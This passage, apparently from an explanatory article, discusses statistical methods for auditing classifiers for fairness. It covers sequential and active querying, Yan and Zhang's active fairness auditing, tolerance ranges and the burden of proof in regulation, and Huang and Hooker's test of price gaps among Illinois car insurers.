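When the gap was far above the tolerance, the method needed about 5% of the 4,000 people. When the gap was near the tolerance, it needed more of them and often reached no verdict. Wrong verdicts were rare, but the method wrongly failed one other model, with a true gap of only 0.9 points, in two of 20 runs.

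The paper reports that an ordinary audit of a fixed sample was always correct in the last case in the table. That audit could not have been wrong, because it used all 3,362 available people and the researchers had calculated the true gap from the same people. The comparison therefore makes the sequential method look worse than it is.

An auditor can also save effort by choosing whom to test instead of sampling at random. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose credit score, from 0 to 100, is above a secret cut-off. The auditor can submit an applicant with a score of 50, then one with 25 or 75 depending on the lender's decision, and keep halving the interval. Seven applications locate the cut-off to within one point. If the auditor already knows how scores are distributed in each group, they can then closely estimate the gap in approval rates.

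Yan and Zhang generalise this approach in *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022). To estimate a gap to within ε, random sampling needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many queries. For some simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of d facts, well-chosen queries can reduce the number to roughly d × log(1/ε), so halving the error adds only about d queries.

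Well-chosen queries can also protect against a firm that changes its model after the audit. If an auditor tests a random half of a group, the firm could later change the group's selection rate by up to 50 percentage points by keeping those decisions and reversing others. Yan and Zhang select queries so that every model consistent with the answers has nearly the same gap. This works only if the new model gives the same answers to those queries and belongs to the same known family, such as models based on weighted sums. An auditor who does not know what kind of model the firm uses, or how applicants' characteristics are distributed, cannot rely on this protection. Yan and Zhang's best deterministic method also takes too much computation to be practical, so they propose a faster randomised one.

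### Objections to deciding from ranges

If regulators decide from ranges, a firm with an unfair classifier could keep using it for years while asking for more data. An employer with 450 applicants a year would need a century to collect the 45,000 in the largest sample above. Huang and Hooker argue that an inconclusive result is not a pass and should lead to more data or to an escalation procedure fixed in advance. A regulator could, for example, give the firm a year to collect data, require human review of rejections in the meantime, and withdraw approval if the result is still inconclusive. Where no realistic sample would be large enough, the regulator could instead check whether the inputs are relevant to the job, or whether a less discriminatory classifier would work equally well.

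The burden of proof gives courts the clear line they need to decide every case, so they do not have to treat 0.76 as the exact ratio. With the sample of 4,000 and 500 people, a plaintiff who must show that the ratio is below 0.8 loses, and so does a firm that must show that it is above 0.8.

The confidence level is part of that choice. Civil courts in the US and UK generally decide facts by what is more likely than not, a much lower standard than 95% confidence. In the same sample, the probability that the true ratio is below 0.8 is about 81%, if the court accepts the uniform prior. A judge could therefore find a breach likely even though the 95% interval is inconclusive. Legislators who adopt the three-way rule should state the confidence level rather than leave it to statistical custom.

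A regulator who uses a range also has to make a value judgement about how large a gap to tolerate. If the gap is between 7.5 and 16.5 points, the classifier breaches a 5-point tolerance and meets a 20-point one, but the result is inconclusive for a 10-point tolerance. Huang and Hooker's own test of 34 car insurers in Illinois shows how much this choice matters. They used 2017 quotes for one type of driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a clean record. After they adjusted for a measure of local risk and for whether an area was in Chicago, prices were $34 to $158 a year higher in areas with mostly non-white residents.

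Huang and Hooker required each insurer to meet two tolerances: a price ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, and a price difference of at most 5% of the average premium, or $18.51. All 34 insurers failed this combined test, although at least two would have passed on the ratio alone. For one of them, Garrison, the 90% interval for the ratio was about 1.08 to 1.11, well within the limits, but its customers in those areas paid about $34 more. Statistics cannot settle whether that difference is acceptable, and the insurance industry also disputes the measure of risk. But a published range lets readers check whether a different tolerance would change the verdict.

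The last objection, that even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant in a huge sample, applies only to tests of whether the gap is exactly zero. In the earlier example of a million applicants from each group, with selection rates of 50.0% and 49.8%, the 95% interval for the gap is about 0.06 to 0.34 points. The classifier is therefore compliant under the three-way rule with any tolerance of 1 point or more, and the large sample makes that verdict more secure. The tolerance must still apply to the rate that matters to the people affected, which in the Boston drug-testing case was the rate of positive tests.
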